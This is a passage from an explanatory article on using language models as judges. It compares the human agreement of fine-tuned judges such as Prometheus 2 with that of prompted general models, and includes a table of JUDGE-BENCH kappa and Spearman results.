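Before correction, the benchmark's judge, a fine-tuned model called Prometheus 2, had a correlation of 0.71. This is far higher than the original Prometheus's 0.24 with the expert in the earlier meeting study. Prometheus 2 had a better base model, but the material was also different. Most of the benchmark's meetings were in Mandarin, and people had written the reference answers by editing replies from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Such references are probably closer to Prometheus 2's training data than a reference answer containing only "[PERSON3]".

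Recalibration would have done little to improve the original Prometheus's scores. Their correlation with human scores was 0.25, and the human scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the best straight-line correction would have produced scores with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The typical error would have been 3.1 points, hardly better than the 3.2 points from giving every answer the average human score.

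### Using a prompted general model

A team can also replace the fine-tuned judge with a prompted general model. This avoids any narrow habits from judge training, but agreement with people still varies widely between tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 prompted models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-judged items. It measured agreement using Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for graded scores. Where the data allow, the last column estimates how well a single person agrees with the combined human judgment.

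| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Single person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural pairs | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.80 | – |
| QAGS, summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat, dialogue | Kappa | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990, safety | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.27 |
| Recipe generation | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| WMT 2020, English to German | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

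Noisy human labels cannot explain all of this variation, because both models hardly agreed with people on Topical Chat even though people agreed with one another reasonably well. A fine-tuned judge's uneven results across domains therefore do not prove that fine-tuning caused them.

Llama-3.1-70B, which a company can run on its own computers, matched GPT-4o's average kappa of 0.28 and came fairly close on graded scores (0.43 compared with 0.50). So a team with private text may not need an outside provider. As a compromise, a team that can send some text out could route only the judge's uncertain items to a stronger model. Better prompts are less reliable. Bavaresco and colleagues tried worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and rewording, and none of them consistently improved agreement.

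Newer models are much better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, GPT-5 scored 84.9% with prompting alone, compared with 64.3% for the larger FARE. But their agreement with human graders is still uneven. On answers to doctors' questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rankings were somewhat similar to those of medical specialists, but GPT-5.5's were not. A stronger general model is therefore a good replacement for a judge that can't follow the maths or the format, but a team whose experts have their own standard still needs to test the new model against those experts' grades.
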